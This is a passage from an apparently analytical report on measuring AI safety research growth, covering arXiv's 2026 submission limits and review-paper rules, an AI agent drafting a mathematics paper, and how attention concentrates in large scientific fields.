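Agents could make that more plausible. Mathematical theory and tests of chatbots need little equipment, so agents might speed them up more than research that requires training large models. The tracker's data contain little evidence on this so far. Its 2026 papers come from the year's earlier conferences, ICLR and ICML, so researchers probably wrote most of them before the break or around the time it began. NeurIPS 2026 will provide a better test because its deadline is in May.

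### arXiv's new limits

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each person submit at most two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this rule a stopgap while arXiv works out good practice for authors who use AI and improves its moderation. There used to be a practical limit on how many independent papers a person could produce, and moderators restricted people who far exceeded it. AI tools have made that limit uncertain.

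Submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, but only two years to almost double again, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers led to nearly 9,000 support tickets.

The limit covers every field. Rejected papers count towards it, and a 2024 rule also stops anyone from having more than three papers under consideration at once, according to The Insider. A paper with several authors counts only towards the uploader's limit, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid the limit by taking turns to upload. Four co-authors could upload eight papers a month between them.

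The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. This is compatible with Contaldi's finding that most of the growth in mathematics came from additional authors, because a few people can create much of the moderators' work without writing most of the papers, and Contaldi's records leave out rejected papers.

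Contaldi also calculated that the limit could affect at most 23.5% of mathematics papers in September 2026, the share with at least one author who had three or more papers that month. The real effect should be smaller, since co-authors can share the uploads.

ArXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first monthly total under the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays, and 52% more than in October 2025. The total might have been higher without the limit. Some authors may also have held papers back until November, which would change monthly counts more than annual ones.

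An earlier rule could have a larger effect on AI safety. The Decoder reported that arXiv now requires computer science review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors can post them. According to 404 Media, arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of existing rules, after AI had made it quick to write papers without new results.

AI safety has many surveys and papers that argue for a research direction. If these made up 10% of a field's preprints and all disappeared from arXiv in one year, true growth of 40% would appear as 26% (1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26). Measured growth would return to 40% the following year, but the count would stay 10% too low. Counting ordinary research papers separately would avoid this error when using arXiv to measure growth across the rule change.

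Since May 2026, authors can also lose access to arXiv for a year if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or leftover chatbot instructions. After the ban, they can post only papers that have passed peer review, according to ETV Bharat (2026). ArXiv still allows researchers to use AI.

Authors can respond to restrictions by posting elsewhere. 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026) reports the journal *Nature*'s estimate that the most popular preprint servers would receive more than 900,000 papers in 2026, 25% more than in 2025. That total counts a paper once for each server that hosts it, so it will grow if authors post the same papers on more servers, even without additional research.

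### More papers without more researchers

Contaldi's own paper shows how AI can raise output without additional staff. Claude Opus 5.5, working as an agent, retrieved the data, did the statistical analysis, made the figures and wrote the first draft. The work took about 3.75 hours, including about 80 minutes of data retrieval that overlapped with the writing. Contaldi interacted with the model about 60 times and estimates that the work would normally have taken at least a working week.

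Assuming a 40-hour week, that cuts the time to a first draft by more than a factor of ten. The speedup for the finished paper was probably smaller. Contaldi asked his first question on 22 October and dated the paper 27 October, so checking and revision may have taken longer than the draft. The project also suited an agent unusually well because all the data were public and it needed no experiments.

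Some AI safety research, including surveys and studies of published test results, has the same advantages. If agents halved the time each of these papers takes, their number could double with no change in the field's full-time-equivalent workforce. Workforce estimates based on paper counts would then be too high.

### Attention in a large field

A field can publish more papers without progressing faster. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that in fields with many new papers each year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already well cited, and new work rarely joins the most-cited group. They suggest that overloaded readers fall back on familiar papers, and that new ideas arrive too quickly for any one to gain wide attention.

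AI safety research, narrowly defined, is still a small field, but many of its authors also need to follow machine learning, a much larger one. Size may not be the only reason that attention in large fields stays with established papers, since these fields also tend to be older and have had more time to settle on classics.

AI search tools might help readers find less familiar work. Kusumegi and colleagues compared people who reached arXiv through Bing and Google before and after Bing added a chatbot in February 2023. Relative to Google users, Bing users opened books 26.3% more often after the change, and the median age of the documents they opened fell by 0.18 years. This comparison avoids the problem with adoption dates because the chatbot's release date did not depend on any researcher's output. The works that LLM adopters cited had only about 2% less citation impact on average.
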